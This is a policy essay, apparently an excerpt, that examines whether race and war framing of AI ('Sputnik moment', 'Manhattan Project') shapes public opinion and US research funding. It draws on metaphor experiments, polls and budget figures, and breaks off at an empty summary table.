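Some people who worry about superintelligence hope that a "warning shot", meaning a limited disaster or a frightening near miss, will persuade governments to act before a much larger disaster. The essay *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, written by advocates of an immediate halt to advances in general AI, explains the appeal. Current AI does far less harm than they expect from future systems, so many people are waiting for more evidence, which a warning shot could supply.

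Panetta wanted fear of an imagined disaster to lead to defences against a foreign attacker, while people who hope for a warning shot expect a real event to lead to limits on AI developers, including American ones. Both assume that the government won't do enough until something frightens it. Easterly wants officials to act on near misses instead of waiting for harm.

History gives some support to the idea that a warning shot can make people take a danger seriously. *Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats Sputnik as an example. Americans had taken little notice of Soviet hydrogen bombs and missile tests, but a harmless satellite alarmed them. Sputnik's main result was a space race, however, so a warning shot can also make governments speed up. An AI disaster that Americans blamed on China might have the same effect, even if it was an accident.

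The summer break-ins were a partial test. Theo Bearman, a researcher quoted by Common Dreams, called the OpenAI incident "a quintessential warning shot". Yet The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is 'Out of Control' the Goal?* (2026) said that "barely anyone treated it as a scandal". *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reported that by early December House Democrats were planning investigations and new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws.

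The security experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) think established security controls can largely manage the threat from AI agents. If they are right, a moderate response to the break-ins was sensible. Otherwise, the break-ins did too little damage to be a good warning. An incident that killed many people would be harder to ignore, but preventing one is among the main reasons for wanting regulation.

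## Whether the wording changes public opinion

People who call AI development a race, or warn of another Pearl Harbor, usually hope to change how their listeners think. Psychologists can test whether wording has this effect by giving people versions of a text that differ by a word or two and comparing their answers. They have run many such experiments on crime, climate change and disease, but very few on AI. A single metaphor seems to move opinion by a few percentage points or not at all, while a longer argument can move it further.

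### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city and asked what the city should do. Half the reports described crime as a wild beast preying on the city, and half as a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. Of the students who read about a beast, 74 per cent suggested enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56 per cent of those who read about a virus. The rest favoured social reform, such as better schools. Only 3 per cent identified the metaphor as an influence on their answer, and most pointed to the crime figures.

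In further experiments, changing one word in the opening sentence was enough to produce a similar gap. But the words made no difference when people only supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor. When the metaphor was in the first sentence, 40 per cent of people who read "beast" wanted information about police and prisons, against 22 per cent of those who read "virus". It had no such effect in the last sentence. The metaphor seems to affect how people interpret what they read next, so "Sputnik moment" might do more in a headline than at the end of an article. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, by the same psychologists, reports an effect even among people who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

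These experiments had no neutral version for comparison. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added one, "Crime is a problem". They also wrote versions without other wording that might reinforce the metaphor, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". In four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, they found no effect of the metaphor, even though the largest had 1,026 participants. In the two experiments that recorded people's views beforehand, readers moved towards enforcement whichever version they read, apparently because of the report of rising crime rather than the metaphor.

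The disagreement was partly about how to classify one of the five policies that people could choose, a neighbourhood watch programme. People who rated the policies for Thibodeau and Boroditsky in 2011 placed it nearer to enforcement, but people who rated it in 2014 placed it nearer to reform. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified it and found the expected effect when they combined their new data with those of Steen and colleagues. About 34 per cent of the people who read about a beast chose enforcement, against 30 per cent of those who read about a virus. They had a reason to reclassify the programme, but the result is fragile because the same data pointed the other way under the old classification.

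Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore ran another experiment without the ambiguous policy. They asked 521 people to choose between more police patrols and better education, and 61 per cent of the beast group chose patrols, compared with 53 per cent of the virus group. The effect size (Cohen's *w*) was 0.09, and researchers conventionally call 0.1 small and 0.3 medium. In the same experiment 71 per cent of Republicans and 49 per cent of Democrats chose patrols, so party made nearly three times as much difference as the metaphor. In their 2011 article they had said that a single metaphor could matter more than party.

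### War metaphors for climate change and disease

The study closest to the vocabulary of AI policy compared "war" with "race". Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017), in *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, gave people a brief article about American efforts to cut carbon emissions. One version called these efforts a war against climate change, another called them a race against it, and a neutral version referred only to the issue of climate change. People who read about a war saw more urgency and risk than people who read about a race, and were more willing to save energy and other resources. People who read the neutral version tended to give answers in between.

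If the same were true of AI, politicians who call it a race would raise less alarm than those who call it a war, and perhaps less than those who use neither word. But the opponent in the climate article is a problem that threatens everyone, while the opponent in an AI race is usually China. Naming a human rival could make "race" sound more urgent than it does in an article about emissions.

Alarm doesn't always turn into support for action. *The climate battle in America* (Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz, 2025) tested a war metaphor for climate change on 63 liberals and 63 conservatives. The metaphor made both groups more afraid, especially Republicans, but it changed attitudes to climate policy mainly among Democrats. With so few people in each group, the difference between the parties could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, a speaker could frighten an audience without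 winning the support that a securitizing move needs.

Psychologists studied war language during the COVID-19 pandemic, while leaders were using it. In *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?*, Panzeri, Di Paola and Domaneschi (2021) had 202 Italians read six short texts about the pandemic in June 2020, either with or without military expressions. After each text, people chose from a list of statements, some of which fitted a wartime outlook, such as that the government could temporarily suspend personal liberties. People who read the military version chose an average of 3.4 of these wartime statements out of a possible 18, and the others chose 3.0, a difference that could well be due to chance.

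Panzeri and colleagues did find that among people who read the military version, those further to the right chose more wartime statements. Among people who read the neutral version, political leaning did not predict the answers, although approval of the regional governor did. War language may therefore influence people who already lean towards the remedies it suggests. But the researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory, and the result fits poorly with the American climate study, in which the metaphor changed attitudes mainly on the left.

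In *It's a war! It's a battle! It's a fight!* (2021), Schnepf and Christmann report three experiments with 1,114 people in Germany and the United States. They compared military words for COVID-19 policies with words that were about as negative but less military, such as "struggle", which helps separate the effect of military language from that of negative language in general. They found only limited evidence that the military words increased people's sense of threat or their support for restrictions.

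War metaphors can also have effects the speaker does not want. Panzeri and colleagues describe research by the psychologists Hauser and Schwarz, who found that describing cancer as an enemy made people less willing to adopt healthy behaviour. One possible reason is that prevention often requires restraint, such as drinking less, whereas people expect to attack an enemy. Much of AI safety also consists of restraint, for example delaying a model's release until testing is finished. War language might therefore make such delays less appealing to the public, though nobody seems to have tested this.

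### Experiments on AI

The closest test of AI race language is an experiment in a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) report the survey, done for the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford, in *Artificial Intelligence*. Everyone read that leading analysts saw an "AI arms race" beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars. A comparison group of 510 people read nothing more, and the others each read one of three further passages.

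The nationalist passage said that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo in which a National Security Council official wrote that "China's 21st Century Manhattan Project" had put China on a path to winning. A passage on the risks of an arms race warned of accidents involving cyber and nuclear weapons, and quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a third world war. The "common humanity" passage described the same dangers but quoted Stephen Hawking, who thought AI could also do good if people managed it properly.

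People then said how far they agreed with two policies. One was for the United States to invest more in military AI, even if this might make the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

| Passage | People | Agreed with more military investment | Disagreed with it | Agreed with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | 49% | 14% | 49% |
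| Nationalist | 505 | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| Risks of an arms race | 493 | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 13% | 51% |

The passage that mentioned a Chinese Manhattan Project did not increase support for military investment. But groups of about 500 are too small to rule out a real change of four or five points, roughly the size that the later crime experiments suggest. Everyone, including the comparison group, had also read about an "AI arms race", so the experiment can measure only the effect of the text added after that phrase, not the effect of the phrase itself.

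Only the passage on risks had a clear effect. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that it lowered agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, but the share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points. The 27 per cent seems to refer to the average answer on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), which fell from about 0.6 to 0.4 among people who gave an opinion.

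Even this effect may not be real. The common humanity passage contained the same warning about accidents and nuclear weapons, word for word, but did not reduce support for military investment. Perhaps Musk's talk of a world war frightened people more, or Hawking's hopeful words reassured them. The result may also be due to chance. Zhang and Dafoe tested three passages on two policies, and six independent comparisons would have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one significant result even if the passages had no effect.

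Many people wanted both military investment and cooperation with China, although politicians often present these as alternatives. People who favoured military investment were almost as likely as anyone else to favour cooperation. The Center for the Governance of AI concluded that anyone who warns about an arms race needs to explain how military investment could make cooperation harder. One of its funders was Good Ventures, a foundation that also supports work on the dangers of AI.

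More recent research on AI has tested other kinds of wording. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) edited published articles to describe AI systems in either human or mechanical terms. For example, one version said that nobody understands how the models "think", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The 718 people who read these articles gave much the same answers whichever version they had read. The views of another 97 people changed substantially after they read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, one of which said that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

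Steen and colleagues similarly found that the subject of a text had more influence than its wording. But the articles about catastrophe used both alarming language and alarming arguments, so it is hard to say how much the nuclear comparison contributed.

Framing AI as broadly good or bad can also change opinion. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an experiment with a national sample of Americans, people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. Pictures of menacing robots from films had no effect by themselves.

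*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* is the nearest thing to a test of a Sputnik-like shock. It asked 42 members of an online group interested in AI risk how likely various forms of cooperation between the United States and China were. About half of them first imagined being an American president who learns that China has made an AI breakthrough. The scenario may have made cooperation seem more likely, which is not what people who fear race language would expect. But we can learn almost nothing about the public from so few volunteers, all from a group interested in AI risk.

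No published experiment appears to have compared "race", "war" or "Sputnik moment" with neutral wording in a text about AI. Researchers could easily run one, for instance by giving people the same news story about DeepSeek with and without Marc Andreessen's "Sputnik moment" comparison. A null result would be hard to interpret, because most participants would already have heard about an AI race many times. One more mention might have little effect even if years of repetition had strongly influenced their opinions. Hou and colleagues also leave open the possibility that gradual, repeated exposure has effects that a single session misses.

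### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls record what people think after that repeated exposure, but the answers depend on the questions, and some sponsors have an interest in the results. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a 2025 Gallup survey conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project. Eric Schmidt founded that organisation, which wants the United States to win its technological competition with China. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* reports the survey's results on weapons.

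*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) presents findings from Change Research, a polling company that often works for Democratic and progressive campaigns. RAND is a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, but it paid for the survey in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) from its own income and donations. Pew Research Center, which published *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), and the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, which published *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), have no obvious stake in the answers.

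| Source | People and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 adults, June 2026 | Which country is more advanced in developing AI? | China 36%, United States 12%, equal 18%, not sure 33% |
| Pew Research Center | The same | How important is it for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI? | Extremely or very 43%, somewhat 34%, not too or not at all 22% |
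| RAND | 2,000 adults, spring 2025 | How important is it, from 0 to 10, for the US to be the world leader in developing and using AI? | 10 out of 10: 37%; 6 or more: 72% |
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup) | 3,128 adults, April–May 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules? | Keep rules 80%, speed 9%, unsure 11% |
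| Axios (Gallup) | The same | Should the US develop AI-enabled weapons? | Support 39%, oppose 48%; support rises to 53% if another country is developing them |
| Swartz (Change Research) | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Stricter AI rules, even if the US might lose its lead to China? | A majority chose stricter rules |
| Program for Public Consultation | 1,202 adults, July–August 2025 | After reading arguments on both sides: should AI that makes important decisions about people have to pass a government test before use? | In favour 79% |

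RAND and Pew asked nearly the same question about American leadership in AI, but RAND's figure was 72 per cent and Pew's was 43. Most of the difference comes from which answers each counted. RAND included every score from 6 upwards, which takes in people who are only mildly in favour. Pew's figure leaves out people who answered "somewhat important", and adding them brings it to 77 per cent. Both surveys found that most Americans would like their country to lead in AI, and that fewer than half feel strongly about it.

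RAND reported that a majority considers American leadership crucial, while Change Research reported that voters put safety first even if the country falls behind China. Both findings can be true because the surveys asked different questions. RAND asked how much people value leadership without mentioning anything they might have to give up for it, while Change Research asked them to choose between leadership and stricter rules. Someone could rate leadership 10 out of 10 in the first survey and still choose the rules in the second.

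The year between the two surveys is unlikely to explain the difference. In March 2025, about when RAND ran its survey, Change Research found majorities both for keeping the American lead and for stricter rules that might make American companies less competitive. In Gallup's survey, 79 per cent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80 per cent wanted to keep safety rules even if this slowed AI down. At least 59 per cent must therefore have given both answers.

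RAND overstated its result when it said the public appears to agree that winning the race should be "a top national priority", because it had not asked about other priorities, such as healthcare or prices. It also described public opinion as in step with the White House, whose action plan called for global dominance in AI. The Trump administration wanted to achieve that partly by opposing regulation, which RAND's question did not cover. The public seems to share the administration's goal but reject its opposition to regulation, at least when pollsters describe the choice in general terms.

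Change Research's question has weaknesses too. It assumes that stricter rules might cost the United States its lead, which many supporters of regulation would deny. It also leaves both the rules and the consequences vague. "Stricter rules" might mean a label on AI-generated videos or a ban on the largest models, and losing the lead to China might mean lower sales or a weaker army. Gallup likewise did not say which safety rules it meant. Swartz reports a majority without giving its size, so it is unclear how many answers a more frightening description of the loss would have to change to reverse the result.

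The finding that 80 per cent want to keep safety rules is more convincing because Gallup's partner, an organisation devoted to competition with China, might have preferred to hear that Americans wanted speed. By contrast, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll that suited its sponsor, the Human Artistry Campaign, which represents actors, musicians and writers. That poll found strong support for AI guardrails and copyright protection.

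### When a rival builds weapons

Support for AI weapons rose by 14 points when Gallup asked people to suppose that another country was developing them, a larger shift than most of the metaphor experiments produced. But Gallup gave people a new fact to consider, not a new metaphor, and it can be reasonable to change one's mind about a weapon because an opponent has it. People who answer two questions may also take the second as an invitation to reconsider. Axios' headline refers to China, but by its own account the question was about another country, not China specifically.

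This result probably explains part of the appeal of race language. A politician who says that China is building something gives listeners a new reason to want it. The truth of such claims therefore matters a great deal, and the "AGI Manhattan Project" that Sam Altman attributed to China in 2017 shows that they may be false.

The same public also favours banning some of these weapons everywhere. The Program for Public Consultation asked whether the United States should work for a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons. Respondents first read arguments on both sides, including that limits on the United States and its allies could give enemies the upper hand. Between 60 and 64 per cent found the arguments against a treaty convincing, but 74 per cent supported it in the end. A person can consistently want the weapons if rivals have them and still prefer that nobody does.

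Gallup's question about "AI-enabled weapons" was also broader than the one about a treaty, since such a weapon may still have a human operator who decides when to fire. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries including the United States and China, asks about several military uses separately for this reason. Support may depend on how much control people keep and on the moral stakes of each use.

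Arguments about competition fared similarly in the Maryland survey's questions on domestic rules. Majorities of 59 to 69 per cent found the arguments against regulating AI convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation. But 77 to 84 per cent found the arguments for regulating it convincing, and 79 per cent ended up supporting government tests. People rarely hear both sides presented so evenly, so the survey is a better guide to what Americans would think after a fair debate than to how they react to a single speech.

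### Whether the language caused these opinions

None of these polls can show that race language caused the opinions they recorded, because the pollsters did not randomly assign who heard it. The people they questioned might have held the same opinions without it. There are a few indirect clues about its effect.

The Program for Public Consultation asked several of its questions in March 2024 and again in the summer of 2025. DeepSeek's "Sputnik moment" and a White House action plan that declared a race for global dominance both came between the two surveys. Support for government tests of AI hardly moved, from 81 to 79 per cent, and support for audits went from 77 to 78. If the language was turning Americans against regulation, the change should have shown up in these answers. Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons did fall, from 81 to 74 per cent, which is probably too much to be chance.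 Talk of a race with China could have contributed, but so could news about drones in war.

Comparing countries suggests the same thing. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found the strongest support for regulating AI in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. Support was therefore stronger in China and the United States, the two countries supposedly in the race, than in Germany or Brazil. The countries differ in too many other ways for this to prove much, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that national talk of winning makes people hostile to regulation.

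Race language is a more plausible cause of the belief that China is ahead. Americans who told Pew that China was more advanced in AI outnumbered those who said the United States was by three to one, although the best publicly available models are American. News stories about Chinese breakthroughs might well have created this impression. But the belief dates back to at least 2018, when 53 per cent of those asked about China in Zhang and Dafoe's survey rated its AI research above average or best in the world, while 46 per cent of those asked about the United States said this of American research. The Center for the Governance of AI suggested that media stories about China catching up might be responsible, but did not test this.

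People outside the United States have a similar impression. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports a global poll by the British firm Public First in which much of the world saw China as the leading AI power. Congressional speeches are unlikely to have persuaded people in so many countries. Cheap Chinese products, or China's wider reputation in manufacturing, might explain the belief better. American alarm could still have influenced opinion abroad through the press.

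In RAND's data, people who were more familiar with AI applications placed more importance on American leadership in AI but were hardly more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND inferred that the worry comes from general views of China rather than fears about AI. This is plausible, though familiarity with applications such as ChatGPT is a poor measure of how often someone has heard politicians talk about an AI race.

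Party differences are equally hard to interpret. In Pew's survey, 54 per cent of Republicans called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats. Republicans may be following President Trump, who has said that the country is in a race for global dominance, or Trump may be telling them what they already believed. The age gap was even larger, from 26 per cent among people under 30 to 56 per cent among those aged 65 and over. Memories of the Cold War may explain this, but older Americans also differ from younger ones in many other ways. A survey that asked the same people the same questions before and after a major speech could help separate these explanations, especially if some of them had not heard the speech.

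## Whether public funding followed

American budgets since 2021 suggest that alarm about an AI race helped officials shift existing research money to AI but brought in little new money.

The figures are easy to confuse because news reports often use "funding" for any of four stages in the budget process. The President sends Congress a request. Congress may pass an authorisation, which sets up a programme and names the sums it may receive, but provides no cash. An appropriation provides the cash, and agencies then spend it, sometimes more slowly than Congress intended. The US fiscal year starts on 1 October, so fiscal 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026.

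### What the NSCAI asked for

In March 2021 the NSCAI asked Congress to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. The government had spent just under $1 billion in fiscal 2020. *Accelerating AI Innovation*, a chapter of the NSCAI's final report, compared the target to federal spending on biomedical research and said that "a lack of national urgency is dangerous" in view of China's progress. The Washington Times (2021) reported that the commissioners wanted $40 billion at once as a "modest down payment" and expected to need hundreds of billions later.

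According to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, the US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025, about a fifth of the commission's $16 billion target for that year.

That was still more than three times the 2020 figure, but the commission may not have caused much of the growth. Before the commission published its final report, the first Trump administration had asked for $1.5 billion for fiscal 2021, an increase of about 50 per cent in one year. Growth from there to $3.3 billion in 2025 averaged only about 22 per cent a year. The comparison is rough, because the $1.5 billion was a request and agencies may have changed what they count as AI research. But spending seems to have grown more slowly after the commission's warning than the administration had planned before it.

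The commission did better with its proposals for new institutions. It wanted an independent National Technology Foundation to turn research into usable technology, and a network of regional innovation clusters. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 instead created a technology directorate inside the National Science Foundation (NSF), and it authorised regional technology hubs. The commission also wanted to triple the number of national AI research institutes. The NSF went further, from funding seven in 2020 to 25 by 2023, though it had already planned eight more when the commission reported.

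The directorate passes the second causal check because the senators who promoted it gave competition with China as a reason. But they had introduced their bill in May 2020, ten months before the commission's final report. The act's largest sum, about $52 billion, went to the chip industry, and Congress had another reason to fund it, a worldwide chip shortage that had stopped production at car factories. Race language probably helped to pass the act, but it did less for research budgets. The act authorised about $15.6 billion for the NSF in fiscal 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion.

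An earlier law, the National AI Initiative Act, authorised more AI research at four agencies. Congress passed it as part of the defence act for fiscal 2021, two months before the commission's final report. The commission had been sending Congress recommendations since 2019, and these may have influenced the law.

### The Pentagon's AI requests

The commission also wanted the Defense Department's annual budget for AI research to reach $8 billion by 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million for fiscal 2021 to $1.8 billion for fiscal 2024, less than a quarter of what the commission wanted. The Pentagon figures are requests, not appropriations, and they depend on which programmes officials label as AI. Officials could count a drone that uses AI to recognise targets as spending on AI or on drones.

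The increase came after the commission's report, so the report could have contributed to it. ChatGPT is an unlikely explanation, because OpenAI released it in November 2022 and the Pentagon published its 2024 request in March 2023, after more than a year of planning. But the Pentagon had already set up a joint AI centre in 2018 and would very likely have increased its requests even without the report.

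Concern about China is also general enough that senators can raise military spending a great deal without accepting any particular claim about an AI race. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee cites threats from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as reasons for a bill of about $1.07 trillion. The committee recommends nearly $92 billion more than the administration's discretionary request and lists the areas that need it, including munitions, drones, missile defence and shipbuilding. AI is not on the list, though it may be part of several items.

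### Science budgets after DeepSeek

In May 2025, four months after DeepSeek's "Sputnik moment", the Trump administration proposed deep cuts to research funding, although Sputnik comparisons are usually used to argue for increases. Its fiscal 2026 request would have cut the NSF, which funds much of the AI research at American universities, from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. It would also have cut the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, by about 40 per cent to $27.5 billion.

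Congress rejected both cuts. The House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026) reports that President Trump signed the act covering the NSF on 23 January 2026. The act gave the agency about $8.75 billion, slightly less than the year before. A separate law in February gave the NIH about $48.7 billion, slightly more than the year before.

Congress may have spared the NSF for reasons other than alarm over DeepSeek. It had also refused to cut the NSF and the NIH during Trump's first term, before DeepSeek existed. Universities and hospitals in every state depend on the two agencies, which gives members of both parties a reason to protect them. Congress also spared the NIH this time, although medical research has little to do with an AI race.

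The reasons appropriators give offer a little support for the argument. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the draft bill for fiscal 2027, recommends $8.8 billion for the NSF and mentions keeping the country at the forefront of AI, quantum science and manufacturing. But the only race against China in the summary is the one to the Moon, which the senators cite in support of NASA's $24.9 billion.

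Researchers may not receive the money that Congress appropriates. At a House Science Committee hearing in July 2026, lawmakers asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the government had held up. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* reports that they also complained of "very large discrepancies" between planned spending and actual allocations for 2026. Kratsios said he did not know the details and that the NSF had to be "more deliberative" about what it funded. He also expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027.

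ChinaTechNews' *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026) quotes members of both parties on China at the hearing. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, warned that the Chinese Communist Party had made AI a priority and was "spending accordingly". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said that the administration was strengthening China's hand while "decimating the US research enterprise". Babin's remark is a reason to spend more, so it is an odd defence of an administration whose adviser expected research funding to fall.

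### An urgent project without a budget

Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the AI-for-science programme, by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes a race for global dominance in AI and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It uses the phrase "subject to available appropriations" six times, and a closing clause applies the same limit to the whole order.

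Because only Congress can appropriate money, these phrases are standard in executive orders and do not show that Trump lacked enthusiasm. The instructions are more informative, since the order gave the Energy Secretary 90 days to identify computers that the government and its industry partners already had, along with any improvements that might help, but set no budget. *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that officials also compared the mission to the Apollo programme.

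The Department of Energy announced $320 million for the Genesis Mission in December 2025 and invited applications for another $293 million in March 2026. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, found in *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* that most of the money came from the department's regular budget, including research already under way. Some came from the tax and spending law that Trump signed in July 2025, which gave the department $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for its nuclear weapons agency.

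That $265 million is the clearest example of extra money. Congress provided it more than four months before the order, so the Genesis Mission's comparison with the Manhattan Project could not have contributed to it, though alarm over DeepSeek may have.

Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, gives a partial breakdown of the $320 million, including $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific computing programme that began in 2001, and $16 million for DIII-D, a fusion experiment that dates from the 1980s. Lockwood believes the department took the $293 million from the research budgets of its own offices, which then had to compete to get it back. He calls this "my understanding", so it is less certain than the breakdown, but it is consistent with IFP's finding that most of the money came from the regular budget. Darío Gil, the Energy Department under secretary who directs the mission, has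 disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

### The $5 billion announcement

On 22 July 2026 Kratsios told the House Science Committee that more than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission (MeriTalk's *Federal agencies commit more than $5B for Genesis Mission*). He said the money would come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, which suggests that most of it was money they already had or expected to receive. E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* likewise described the announcement as part of an effort to reshape federal science spending.

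Some of the total may not be money. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) refers to "Federal commitments" and lists datasets and research facilities as well as grants among the agencies' contributions. Here are the largest sums individual agencies have made public, from AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), GovConWire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* and the Department of the Interior's *Interior Highlights Scientific Leadership Supporting the Genesis Mission*.

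| Agency | Amount | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Over $1.3 billion | Fiscal 2027 budget, which Congress had not yet passed |
| Pentagon | Over $200 million | Fiscal 2026 budget |
| NSF | Up to about $560 million | $380 million for automated laboratories, set up with the Astera Institute; the rest for data |
| Department of Energy | Over $250 million | The department's own budget, for research awards |
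| Department of the Interior | About $110 million | Fiscal 2025 and 2026 budgets |
| NASA | Over $100 million | NASA's estimate for "the next few years" |

These sums come to about $2.5 billion, half of the $5 billion Kratsios announced. More than half of the $2.5 billion was Pentagon money for a budget year that had not begun. Interior's total includes money from fiscal 2025, which ended almost eight weeks before Trump signed the order. Other agencies, such as the health department, presumably account for much of the rest, but no published breakdown separates new money from old. The government has not shown that any of the $5 billion was new money that Congress provided because of the mission.

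Companies have pledged a further $2.5 billion in computing time, model access and other support, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Google's share includes $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. These contributions are not public funding, and they probably cost the companies less than their stated value.

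The mission has nevertheless changed what researchers work on. By October 2026 it included 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). That month the department announced another $159 million for larger projects and $96 million for early-career researchers, according to *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026). These awards are new money for the scientists who receive them, even if the department has taken it from other fields.

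The department's request for fiscal 2027 would cut funding for modelling the Earth and its environment by 76 per cent and focus the remaining work on "harnessing AI" and the Genesis Mission, AIP reports. In April, Liu (2026) noted in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that the administration presented the mission as competition with China while the agencies leading the work faced large cuts.

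### What Congress has offered

The White House also requested $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office at the Energy Department to support the mission and build supercomputers, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. In November a Senate committee proposed capping Genesis-related work across three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million, and it is not clear how much of that would be new money. Congress has not passed the final budget, and a stopgap law keeps the department at the previous year's funding level until 11 December 2026. Wilkinson quotes Gil as saying that the mission is "limited by funding" and that he has no bigger priority than Congress.

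Congress's decisions are better evidence than agency spending of whether the Manhattan Project comparison persuades anyone. Agencies have to follow a president's order whichever historical event it mentions, so their $5 billion could reflect Trump's authority alone. Members of Congress can refuse, and so far they have refused most of what the White House wanted.

IFP thinks part of the problem is that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while the Genesis Mission had 26 official challenges. The list has since grown to 33, ranging from fusion power to childhood cancer. IFP recommends choosing a few goals with measurable results, such as a stated cut in the cost of nuclear power, and thinks Congress should then provide more money. This is sensible advice, though it would disappoint members of Congress whose local laboratories work on the other challenges.

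The Energy Department had proposed a similar programme, FASST, under President Biden, before the comparison was made, but it never got beyond planning. The department would probably have done some of this work anyway, so the White House's support seems to explain only why the mission went further than FASST and spread to other agencies.

### Other explanations

Commercial promise is the most obvious alternative explanation for rising AI budgets. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to CSIS. Investment on this scale could make lawmakers more willing to support AI research, but it could also persuade them that companies will pay for it. CSIS argues against relying on companies because public money pays for early research that private investors neglect, including work on how AI models reach their answers.

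Lobbying could explain who benefits from the funding better than it explains the total amount. OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and other companies have joined the mission's consortium, where they contribute tools and computing and gain access to the Energy Department's data and expertise. Lockwood points out that applicants for the $293 million essentially had to include an industry partner. That rule helps AI companies, but the department also had its own reason for it, since companies have more computing power and lead in building AI models. The effect of lobbying is also hard to separate from the effect of race language, because companies use that language when they lobby.

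ChatGPT made AI familiar to the public and to politicians, which may explain part of the increase in non-defence research by 2025. It cannot explain the growth the Trump administration had planned for 2021. Congress still did not adopt the commission's targets after ChatGPT's release, probably in part because the federal deficit makes any large new programme harder to pass.

Canada raised its AI funding with much less talk of war. In March 2017, four months before China published its national AI plan, the government announced C$125 million for a national AI strategy. It added about C$444 million in its 2021 budget and C$2.4 billion in April 2024, most of it for computing power. Ministers spoke mainly about jobs, economic growth and keeping talented researchers in Canada. These pledges cover several years, so they are not directly comparable with annual American spending.

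The largest Canadian increase came about sixteen months after ChatGPT's release, which is consistent with commercial promise as the motive. If Canada spends the 2024 money over five years, the annual amount will be about the same share of its economy as $4.5 billion would be of the American economy. That is more than the $3.3 billion the American government spent on non-defence AI research in 2025. Evidently, a government can justify such spending without invoking Sputnik or the Manhattan Project. But Canada doesn't have America's military role or its rivalry with China, so American politicians might still find it harder to secure funding without mentioning a race.

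### Requests and results

The causal case in each row is for the claim that race or wartime language produced the result.

| Request | Result | Strength of the causal case |
|---|---|---|
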